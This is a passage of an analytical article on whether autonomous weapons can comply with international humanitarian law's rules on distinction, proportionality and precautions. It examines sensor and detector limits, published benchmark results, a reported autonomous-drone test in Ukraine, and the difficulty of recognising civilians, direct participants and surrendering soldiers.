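# Why sparing civilians may be harder for autonomous weapons than hitting targets

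## What the law asks of an attacker and how an autonomous weapon selects a target

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Examples include landmines, the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect something to strike. Anyone who uses such a weapon must follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires attackers to aim only at military targets and to spare civilians and other protected people.

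A weapon that reliably picks out only tanks may still not reliably spare people. Its sensors may not register a family sheltering behind the tank, and its software may go on matching the tank's outline after the crew has climbed out to surrender. Whether hitting the right target and sparing the wrong one are one technical problem or two, and which is harder, depends on exactly what the law requires and on where, between sensor and explosion, a person can come to harm.

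### Which weapons count as autonomous

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the definition above the "standard" view. The US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and many states use some version of it, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select a target and apply force to it without waiting for a person to act. The weapon may be purely mechanical or run on AI, and it may be anti-materiel (designed to attack equipment and structures) or anti-personnel (designed to attack people). It still counts if a supervisor watches it and can call it off. Autonomy in other functions is not enough, so the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes weapons that only navigate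 by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It said that it had no fully autonomous weapons by this definition. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition fits very few machines and departs from how most people now use the term. The broad definition is also better for comparing the two tasks because it includes weapons that have been in use for decades. It is close to the wording that a UN expert group of states adopted by consensus in September 2026. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

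According to the ICRC, armed forces now mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who watches and can intervene, though mines are the major exception.

### The rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to Wikipedia's entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, it had 175 ratifications as of June 2025; the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The core duties still bind these states as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and applies without a treaty. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) matches the Protocol's main rules on attacks with their customary counterparts.

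Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 states the basic rule and Article 51 adds detail. Civilians lose protection only while they participate directly in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will nearly always meet this test, and a civilian lorry meets it while carrying soldiers to the front but not afterwards.

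Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The word "specific" is hard to apply to weapons that select targets from a general description. Bruun and colleagues record a disagreement over whether a class of objects, such as enemy tanks of a certain type, can be a "specific military objective", or whether the attacker must have a particular tank in mind.

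If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. The Protocol does not quantify how much doubt bars an attack.

The law also protects some members of the armed forces, such as medical and religious personnel, and fighters who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). Under Article 41, a fighter is hors de combat if the enemy has captured him, if he clearly shows that he intends to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article covers anyone whom an attacker recognises *or should recognise* as hors de combat, so an attacker's failure to notice is not by itself an excuse. How much an attacker should notice depends on what he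 can reasonably find out. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that defends the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, with a helicopter crew supporting them from the air, who mostly cannot.

All of these people are protected persons, meaning that an attacker may not make them the object of attack. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) covers bystanders, the civilians whom nobody aims at but who are close enough to be hurt. It bans attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Someone must judge before the attack whether the harm would be excessive, and the Protocol gives no formula for doing so.

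Article 57 requires precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

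The law therefore permits some civilian deaths. An attacker may strike a tank knowing that the blast will kill someone nearby, if the tank is a lawful target, the attacker has taken the feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses this point to answer critics who would rule out a weapon because it will sometimes hit civilian objects. It is a sound reply to those critics, but it also means that the number of dead civilians cannot by itself establish whether an attack was lawful. A civilian may die because the attacker mistook them for a fighter, because the attacker chose a weapon carelessly, or in an attack that met every rule.

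### Who has to comply

All of these duties fall on people. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Bruun and colleagues treat it as well established that the law binds humans and not machines. If a machine shoots a surrendering soldier, the commander who activated it may have broken the law, but the machine has not.

Autonomy changes when an attacker must judge a strike. A soldier with a rifle decides about the person in front of him, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, place or time of the strike. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it could make throughout the area and period in which it stays active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. Bruun and colleagues report that states broadly accept that the user may rely on the weapon's functions for part of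 this work, but disagree about how far.

The law therefore deals with a weapon's technical errors by requiring a person to foresee them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that distinction regulates how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves, so even a weapon that distinguishes poorly may be lawful where no civilians are present. The ICRC agrees that circumstances matter but insists that weapons whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain are unlawful in all circumstances, because using them amounts to firing without knowing what they will hit. Under both positions, the user needs to know how the weapon behaves when something other than its intended target comes into view.

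### From activation to impact

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy tanks along ten kilometres of road. The steps below are simplified, and real software may merge several of them or repeat them many times a second, but each step can fail separately.

Before launch, engineers or operators define a target profile, the sensor readings that make the weapon treat something as a target. For a tank, the profile might combine the shape of the hull, the heat of the engine and a range of speeds. A mistake in the profile affects every later step. If the profile also fits heavy construction vehicles, the munition can work as designed and still destroy an excavator with its driver inside.

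An autonomous weapon's sensors can measure heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals, according to the ICRC. No sensor measures civilian status or the wish to surrender. Software would have to infer these from the measurements, and its designers may not have tried to make it do so. Smoke, darkness, distance or a wall can also prevent the sensors from detecting a person.

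The next step is detection, in which the software separates candidate objects from the background. A munition designed to attack tanks needs to detect vehicles. Detecting people doesn't help it find tanks, so its designers may have left that out.

In the classification step, the software compares each candidate with the target profile and gives the match a confidence score. A weapon can mistake a protected person for a target at this step. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands, whose movements may look to the sensors like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The ICRC also describes a weapon set to find the repurposed utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. A landmine has only the crudest version of this step, because it explodes when enough weight presses on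 the plate, regardless of who is standing there.

If the score exceeds a confidence level called the threshold, the system treats the match as a target and the munition dives.

Perhaps only seconds pass between the match and the impact, but that can be long enough for a crew to surrender or a car to pull alongside. During this interval, the Article 57 duty to call off an attack can be met only if someone is still watching or the designers have built in a way to abort it.

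The last step is the physical effect. The warhead may miss, and even when it hits, blast and fragments spread beyond the vehicle and injure people however the software classified them. Suppose every earlier step went right, and the software correctly scored a tank far above the threshold and a woman walking past it near zero. The explosion can still kill her. People who are nowhere near the strike can also die. Lundgren and Wood note that systems designed to engage only materiel can cause deaths when debris from what they hit falls on inhabited areas.

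### Counting right and wrong classifications

Four terms describe how well the classification step works. In a hypothetical test, a system examines 100 real targets and 100 protected persons or objects.

| | System classifies it as a target | System does not classify it as a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Real target (100)** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (missed targets) |
| **Protected person or object (100)** | 5 (false positives) | 95 (correctly ignored) |

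The true-positive rate is the share of real targets that the system classifies as targets, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of protected persons or objects that it wrongly classifies as targets, here 5%. Precision is the share of everything classified as a target that really is one. In this test the system made 95 such classifications and 90 were right, so its precision is about 95%. Precision changes with the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines, so this figure holds only for an even mix of targets and protected persons or objects.

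These numbers all depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it so that the system picks out 70 of the real targets and 1 of the protected people, the true-positive rate falls to 70%, the false-positive rate falls to 1%, and precision rises to 70 out of 71, or nearly 99%. Fewer protected people die by mistake, but more enemy tanks get away. To this extent, the two legal demands look like one problem, because a single setting trades one kind of error against the other.

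The table counts the woman beside the tank as a success, because she is among the 95 whom the system correctly ignored. A person whom the sensors never registered would also count as a success, because the system cannot classify someone as a target without detecting them. Failing to detect people therefore does not raise the false-positive rate and can even lower it. But it endangers bystanders, because neither the weapon nor anyone relying on its sensors can hold back for a person who is missing from the data. A low false-positive rate helps predict whom the weapon will aim at, but is very little evidence of who will be nearby when the warhead explodes.

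### Software that recommends targets to people

The same four measures apply to decision-support systems, which process information and may recommend targets but leave the use of force to people. These systems have drawn attention because of their reported use by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They are not autonomous weapons, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can trigger force immediately, with no human input, whereas one by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it.

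Blanchard and Bruun also place autonomous weapons and decision-support software at different points in military planning. An autonomous weapon operates during a mission, whereas decision-support software may have shaped the list of targets long before the mission begins. A human reviews the software's recommendations before a strike, but this check can be weak. People tend to trust what a computer tells them, a habit known as automation bias, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the reviewer may become a passive approver of the system's recommendations. In that case, a false positive leads to an attack in nearly the same way as it would with an autonomous weapon, with only a few seconds of human attention added.

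## Recognising a military target

Machines recognise military targets best when the target is equipment made for war. A tank has a distinctive shape, great weight and a hot engine, and its crew can do little to change any of these. Few civilian objects combine them. Its legal status is stable too: parked, moving or firing, a tank is nearly always a military objective. Once a sensor and its software have established what the object is, little remains to settle about whether an attacker may aim at it. (A stable signature is also easy to copy, which is why decoys work.)

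Engineers took advantage of such signatures long before neural networks could find a vehicle in a photograph.

### Radar-homing missiles and close-in guns

A radar-homing missile, also called an anti-radiation missile, attacks the radars that direct enemy air defences. These radars must send out radio pulses to work, and the missile's receiver detects them. Software measures properties such as the frequency of the pulses and the interval between them, compares these with stored values for enemy radars, and steers the missile towards the source if they match. The target profile is thus a radio signal that the target itself broadcasts. The crew can switch the radar off, which may make the missile miss, but the radar then cannot direct air defences.

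*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* acknowledges that radar-seeking missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, whose signals can resemble those of military radar. The receiver also detects only radio waves, so a technician standing beside the antenna has no effect on the missile's course.

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar measures the distance, speed and heading of whatever approaches, and its software opens fire if the track fits that of an attacking missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a person has almost no time to deliberate. An attacking missile is about the clearest target in war, because it has no civilian counterpart and nobody is on board. The gun uses the missile's movement only to identify it, and nothing the missile does in its last seconds could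 give it legal protection.

Aircraft are a little harder to recognise. Nathan Wood writes in the article just mentioned that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry transponders that identify them to their own side. The speed difference holds for fighters, but military transport planes fly at roughly airliner speeds. Transponders help a gun crew recognise friends, but an aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily an enemy.

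### Cameras on drones

A camera gives a weapon much more information than a radio receiver does, but also many more ways to misidentify a target. Developers build a detector by training a neural network on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle or person. The network then draws its own boxes on new images and gives each one a category and a confidence score. It learns the target profile from its training examples, not from a written description of a tank, so an engineer cannot read off which objects will match it, as one can with a list of radio frequencies.

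Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The score combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of objects it finds, across all confidence thresholds. A score of 35 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 35% of the objects. The measure is most useful for comparing categories and conditions within one test.

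*LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more accurate recent detectors. It was tested on VisDrone, a public collection of photographs that drones took over Chinese cities and suburbs. The detector scored 64.4 for cars, 56.2 for buses, 40.0 for trucks and 34.9 for pedestrians. Object size probably explains much of this spread. Across all categories, the detector scored 62.9 for large objects and 27.6 for small ones (less than 32 by 32 pixels in area).

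A camera good enough to recognise a tank can be nearly useless for recognising a person beside it. Suppose an image 640 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground. Seen from directly above, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide fills about 1,000 pixels, while a person half a metre across fills about 10.

Higher-resolution images improve detection but slow it down. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the height and width of the images they fed to an existing detector, its score rose from 29.4 to 37.4, but its speed fell from about 52 images a second to 12. They ran these tests on a desktop graphics card, which has more computing power than a small expendable drone is likely to carry.

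These are all civilian scenes, but *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used real military ones. The team, from European research institutes and defence firms, filmed battle tanks, armoured carriers, civilian cars and people in France and Norway, then tested publicly available detectors trained only on civilian images. On aerial footage, the best detector scored 27.1 even under a lenient rule that accepts boxes overlapping the correct one by at least half. Under a stricter rule, none reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air. Some of the lost points matter little, such as those lost when a detector boxed a tank but left out its gun barrel.

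Training on military images would probably raise these scores considerably. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on drone images of tanks, radars, artillery, soldiers and other military categories, and it scored between 60 and 70 under the lenient rule. The two teams used different images, so the gap cannot be attributed to training alone.

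Liezenga and colleagues also found that none of their detectors passed 60 under the strict rule except when finding people who appeared large in the image. This complicates the idea that machines detect vehicles better than they detect people. Detectors have trouble with small objects, not with the human form in particular, and people usually look small from a drone.

None of these scores measures how well a detector distinguishes military targets from civilians and civilian vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks and civilian vans into one "vehicle" category because the civilian training data had no tanks. A detector therefore earned full credit for finding a van. Shuvo and colleagues had a category for soldiers but none for civilians.

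van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, came closer to the question by asking models to name the vehicle in a photograph. The models choose whichever written description best fits the image. With 18 types to choose from, including the T-72 and the Leopard 2, the best model was right 88.5% of the time without any training on the task, where guessing would give under 6%. That is impressive, but every photograph showed a military vehicle. The test could not reveal how often a model would take a farmer's lorry for an army truck.

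### Cover, smoke and darkness

Vehicles in war are often partly out of sight, and the kind of cover matters as much as the amount. When van Woerden and colleagues artificially masked about 80% of the image, one model lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy under broad vertical bars and 60.2 points under streaks resembling rain. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, perhaps a turret or a set of wheels, whereas streaks break up every part of it. Additional training was not a simple fix, since training only the final layer of another model raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0% but made it more fragile under simulated snow.

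Weather and light also matter because they change the camera's images. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector only on cloudy scenes and then tested it in other conditions.

| Conditions in the test images | All objects | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, as in training | 34.8 | 23.6 | 59.4 |
| Dusk | 30.2 | 18.9 | 60.0 |
| Sunny | 28.4 | 16.9 | 49.3 |
| Fog | 26.7 | 15.3 | 52.1 |
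| Night | 22.0 | 9.7 | 45.7 |

At night, the score fell by about a quarter for large objects and by more than half for small ones. Sunshine also lowered the scores, although it does little to obscure objects. The likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and the conditions it is used in. Poor visibility is only one example of such a difference.

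In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors designed to find missing people from drones. They report the share of people each detector found, which is easier to interpret than average precision. In clear daylight, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of people. Heavy simulated smoke cut this to between 15% and 41%, and heavy dust to between 5% and 16%. When the researchers darkened the images to match a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone.

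Simulated darkness might exaggerate the problem, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried one detector on 300 real photographs taken at dusk or night. It found 2 of 759 people, and 4 after further training on darkened images. Darkness may not explain the whole failure, because the photographs showed city streets and the detector had been trained on staged rescues. All these tests used images from ordinary colour cameras. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal cameras, which record heat and need no daylight, for night searches, but they did not test any. The "thermal" and "night vision" images that Shuvo and colleagues used are recoloured ordinary photographs, so they do not show how well detectors work with thermal cameras either.

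Most of these failures give no warning. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator looking at a frame without boxes cannot tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed. Simulated sun glint caused the opposite error, raising one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, and barely half of its boxes contained a person. In a rescue, false alarms waste an operator's time, but an anti-personnel weapon with the same detector and no operator would fire at whatever was in the boxes.

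### When is distinction only object recognition?

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that if recognising equipment is largely a solved kind of problem, distinction may be too, at least for anti-materiel weapons. In a war between regular armed forces, he reasons, much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment. The attacker mainly has to determine whether an object is military equipment or stores, such as a tank, jet fighter or ammunition depot, and if it is, the law usually permits an attack on it. Wood calls this "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". An anti-materiel weapon then only needs to recognise the signatures of particular enemy equipment reliably, and it can combine cameras with radar, heat and sound sensors to do so. He acknowledges that the duties of precaution and proportionality still apply.

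Wood acknowledges that some anti-tank weapons detect vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and may attack heavy construction or farm machinery that produces similar readings. He argues that this error is predictable, so the commander can take it into account. Using the weapon near such machines may be unlawful, but it may also be lawful if destroying the enemy's tanks is vital, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive.

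This is a reasonable defence of the weapon's legality, but it concedes that the weapon cannot tell an excavator from a tank. The commander and his intelligence staff have to make that distinction instead, by knowing where the excavators are. Errors also become harder to predict as sensors become more sophisticated. It is easy to guess that a vibration sensor will react to a bulldozer, but finding out which civilian vehicles a neural network will mistake for a tank requires testing it on a great many of them.

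If the weapon also had a camera and attacked only when both the camera and the vibration sensor indicated a tank, it would spare many excavators. It would also miss more tanks, especially in smoke or darkness.

Objects that are military only by use or location pose a more serious problem, which better recognition does not solve. Under Article 52, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, but a bridge may qualify because of where it stands and a van because of what it is carrying. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles to move supplies, evacuate the wounded and carry assault troops, and he accepts that this complicates identification for humans and machines alike. A van carrying assault troops is a target and one evacuating the wounded may be entitled to protection, but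 a perfect detector would identify both simply as vans.

Even an ammunition depot, which is on Wood's list of easy targets, can look like any other warehouse from above. Fuel stores raise the same problem. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Russian drone programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians.

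A commander can decide in advance that a bridge is a military objective and give the weapon its coordinates. This works because the bridge is fixed and its status is unlikely to change before impact, but it does not work for a weapon that must find supply vans on its own. Wood's argument is therefore strong for tanks, warships and missiles, but it weakens as armies come to depend on ordinary vehicles and buildings.

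### The test near Bakhmut

Soldiers are harder to recognise than tanks, yet drones may already have found and killed some without a person choosing them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine New Scientist in June 2026 about a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, with no video feed or connection to an operator, to search for and attack targets autonomously. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

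Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and stresses that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. According to Small Wars Journal, if true, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat, excluding landmines.

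If this is true, small drones could find and hit both people and a vehicle on a battlefield in 2024 with nobody guiding them. The published accounts leave out how many of the ten drones struck anything, whether several attacked the same target, and how many soldiers in the area they failed to find, so we can't tell how well the drones performed. A good detector with few targets to find could have produced the same result, two dead soldiers and a truck hit, as a poor detector with many.

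The test provides almost no evidence about whether the drones would spare people they should not attack. The later flights looked for what the drones had destroyed, and the accounts do not mention anyone the drones detected and left alone, or whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones struck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, writes that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even after the strike. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about missing operator logs and video. A drone could store its own recordings, but one that explodes on impact is likely to destroy them.

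Kokhanovskyy's own description suggests that the drones were meant to kill everything they detected. If so, any protection civilians had came from the choice of where to send the drones. Such a test can succeed completely without the software having to tell a soldier from a civilian.

### What happens after a miss

An attacker usually loses little when a detector overlooks a tank, because he can send another munition or use a different weapon. If each munition independently has a 60% chance of finding and hitting the tank, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84% with two munitions and about 94% with three. A mediocre detector can therefore be part of an effective weapon if munitions are cheap.

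This reasoning has limits. The chances are not independent if the same smoke blocks every camera's view, so a third munition may do no better than the first. The attacker also has to know that he missed, and he may not if the munition fails without any sign. Some targets don't allow a second attempt. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away, and if a close-in gun misses an incoming missile, the ship may be lost. Even an ordinary delay can do harm if the tank shells the attacker's troops in the meantime.

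After most failed anti-materiel attacks, though, the attacker can try again. Nothing can remedy the mistaken killing of a protected person, and each further attempt adds to the risk of one. If each munition has a 2% chance of striking a protected person in error, and these chances are again independent, sending three raises the risk to nearly 6%.

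## Recognising people the law protects

Article 50 of Protocol I defines civilians by exclusion, as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few other groups of fighters. The category covers a nurse, a farmer with a hunting rifle, a teenager in a camouflage jacket and a newborn baby. A 2019 policy note by Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, gives a similar rule for wars against non-state armed groups, under which members whose continuous function is to fight are lawful targets and everyone else is a civilian.

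Engineers can collect pictures of every type of tank an enemy owns but not of every person who isn't a fighter, so a weapon will eventually encounter people who don't look like anyone in the pictures.

### Software that meets someone new

An image classifier normally assigns every image to one of the categories in its training data, even when the image belongs to none of them. Open-set recognition is the harder task of classifying familiar objects correctly while also detecting unfamiliar ones.

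Suppose a network has learned two categories, soldier and civilian, and computes a raw score for each, *s* and *c*. A standard formula called softmax turns these into a confidence that the person is a soldier:

e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*c*)

With raw scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95%. With −5 and −8 it is still 95%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. But scores this low suggest that the person resembles neither category. A beekeeper in a hooded suit could get scores of −5 and −8, and the software would classify the beekeeper as a soldier with 95% confidence.

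Many detectors avoid this trap by scoring each category separately. The beekeeper's two confidence scores would then both be below 1%, and the software could report that neither category fits. This only helps if unfamiliar people get low raw scores, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A network that learned about civilians from photographs of city shoppers has learned what separates soldiers from shoppers. Green clothing and a long object over the shoulder may be enough for it to identify a soldier, and a farm worker in green carrying a hoe has both. Engineers can also make the software reject any image that differs too much from its training examples, but they have to decide where to set the limit, and they need pictures of the kinds of people they left out of training to test it.

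A safer design follows from the legal rule that an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. The weapon could have a strict profile for enemy soldiers and spare everyone who does not match it, so it would not need a model of what civilians look like.

This design does not spare protected people who look like soldiers. A man surrendering, a man unconscious in a ditch and a medic may all wear the enemy's uniform, so the weapon will attack them unless it recognises more than the uniform. A weapon that fails to recognise people's legal status may therefore spare some and attack others. The table assumes a weapon that attacks anyone in enemy uniform and spares everyone else.

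| Person | What the sensors would have to establish | What the weapon does if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian with a rifle | Whether he is using it to take part in the fighting | Spares him |
| Lookout or supply carrier in civilian clothes | What his act is for and what harm it will directly cause | Spares him, though he may be a lawful target |
| Surrendering soldier | That he has clearly signalled surrender and stopped fighting | Attacks him |
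| Unconscious or badly wounded soldier | That he cannot defend himself | Attacks him |
| Medic in uniform | That his duties are medical | Attacks him |

### Uniforms and guns

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats recognising uniforms as something machines can already do. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), also regards it as object recognition that doesn't require guessing what anyone is thinking. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target at any time, even asleep, unless he is hors de combat or has medical or religious duties.

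Heller's figures come from two companies and date from 2020 or earlier. Software from Malong Technologies sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. A security product from Patriot One recognised certain types of weapon, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. Current models are probably better at both tasks, but a photograph of a jacket for sale is much easier to classify than a muddy jacket seen from a drone. Neither figure measures how often the software would mistake a civilian's clothes for a uniform or a tool for a rifle.

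Heller took both figures from the legal scholar Elliot Winter, who thinks machines now recognise objects as well as people do. Wood nevertheless lists Winter among the critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can comply with the principle of distinction. The two positions are compatible, because the critics mainly object that machines lack judgement about what they detect.

Wood acknowledges that in failed states and civil wars, civilians may need to carry the same weapons as fighters and may look just like them. Article 36 maintains that detecting a firearm could never be enough to make its holder a target, even in combination with data about clothing, gestures, height and location.

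Wood proposes that the weapon hold fire until the person commits a hostile act. Under this rule, its software would have to determine whether someone is armed and, if so, whether he is using the arms in a way that makes him a target, for example by aiming at the attacker's troops. Wood argues that object recognition is suited to both tasks.

This answer works well for an armed civilian who isn't using his weapon, such as a farmer with a rifle on his back, but less well once shooting starts. A shopkeeper firing at looters is using his weapon, but to defend himself, not to take part in the war. To tell him from a fighter, the software must identify the people he is shooting at as well as the gun. The weapon must also be able to wait and watch, which may be impossible for a munition that makes a single fast pass.

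An autonomous weapon can fail even at the first step, recognising what a person is wearing or carrying. Wood imagines an armed quadcopter that recognises combat dress very reliably but weapons only moderately well. It mistakes mops and brooms for rifles, and telephone receivers for pistols.

Human Rights Watch proposed a harder case, which Heller examines at length. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The organisation argues that a soldier would understand her fear and the children's game, while an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

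Heller replies that if the guns are visibly toys, the weapon only has to recognise them as toys. If they look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the weapon has to understand the words, and translation software may do this better than a foreign soldier. If the guns look real and nothing she shouts identifies them as toys, he concedes that a human would be better at recognising play.

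His second step assumes the weapon can hear her. A ground robot with a microphone might, but a drone some distance away probably could not over the noise of its rotors. The case Heller concedes is therefore the realistic one for many weapons.

### Lookouts and supply carriers

Civilians can lose their protection without touching a gun. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act must meet three criteria to count as direct participation in hostilities.

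- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** There must be a direct causal link between that harm and either the act itself or a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side in the conflict and to the detriment of another.

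A camera can show that a man is on a roof with a mobile phone, and perhaps that he can see a road on which troops are moving. Whether he meets the threshold of harm depends on what he is saying. He is probably participating directly in hostilities if he is giving a mortar crew the troops' position, but not if he is telling his sister to stay at home. Intercepting the call might reveal which he is doing, but that takes equipment, a translation and knowledge of who is on the line.

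For a supply carrier, causation is usually the difficult criterion. Delivering ammunition to soldiers who are firing at the front is direct participation, whereas driving the same crates from a factory to a distant depot is generally too remote from any particular harm to count. The lorry, driver and cargo may be identical in both cases, so the software would have to determine where the lorry is going and predict what will happen when it arrives.

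The ICRC illustrates the required link to the conflict with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as his participation lasts. From examples like this, the ICRC concludes that protection depends on status, conduct, intent and causality, which cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. The advocacy group Article 36 describes direct participation as a fluid category that sensors cannot easily detect.

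Heller thinks critics exaggerate the role of intent. He quotes the ICRC's own guidance, under which the nexus concerns "the objective purpose of the act" and not each participant's mindset. He is right that nobody has to know what the thief is thinking, but a camera may not be able to detect an objective purpose either. Investigators might establish it from the thief's contacts, payments or orders. A weapon is unlikely to detect any of these as he runs from the base with a crate.

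People make mistakes about such acts too. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Observers had seen him load containers of water into his car, and the US military believed that the containers held explosives. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article on AI targeting, compares this with an Israeli missile strike in November 2023 that killed a woman and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded water jugs into a car. The article suggests that software trained on past car bombs may have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that this is impossible to know. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about software, but better evidence that loading a car can look the same whether the cargo is a bomb or drinking water.

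Wood accepts much of this. He lists lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes by phone, supply carriers and people who lay improvised bombs as participants who can be hard to detect. A cautious program, he writes, would treat them all as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It would therefore spare the man directing mortars by phone as well as the man phoning his sister. Troops under mortar fire may not tolerate that for long, and whoever controls how much evidence the program requires can lower the threshold.

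A tempting substitute for the legal test is a proxy that sensors can measure. Article 36 gives the example of signature strikes, drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour or other characteristics seem to match those of militants. People decided on these strikes, but they used reasoning similar to that behind a target profile. Article 36 warns that such profiles can weaken the protection of civilian men of military age, who share their age and sex with most fighters.

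### Surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising an intention, because the actions that signal it vary between countries and between types of military unit.

Wood and Heller answer that Article 41 protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender. A soldier who has privately decided to give up but keeps shooting is still a lawful target. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, soldiers usually surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of shelter with their hands up. An aircrew waggles the aircraft's wings, and a ship lowers its flag. Wood adds that these gestures generally involve giving up the means to fight, so the weapon can look for a rifle on the ground and empty hands.

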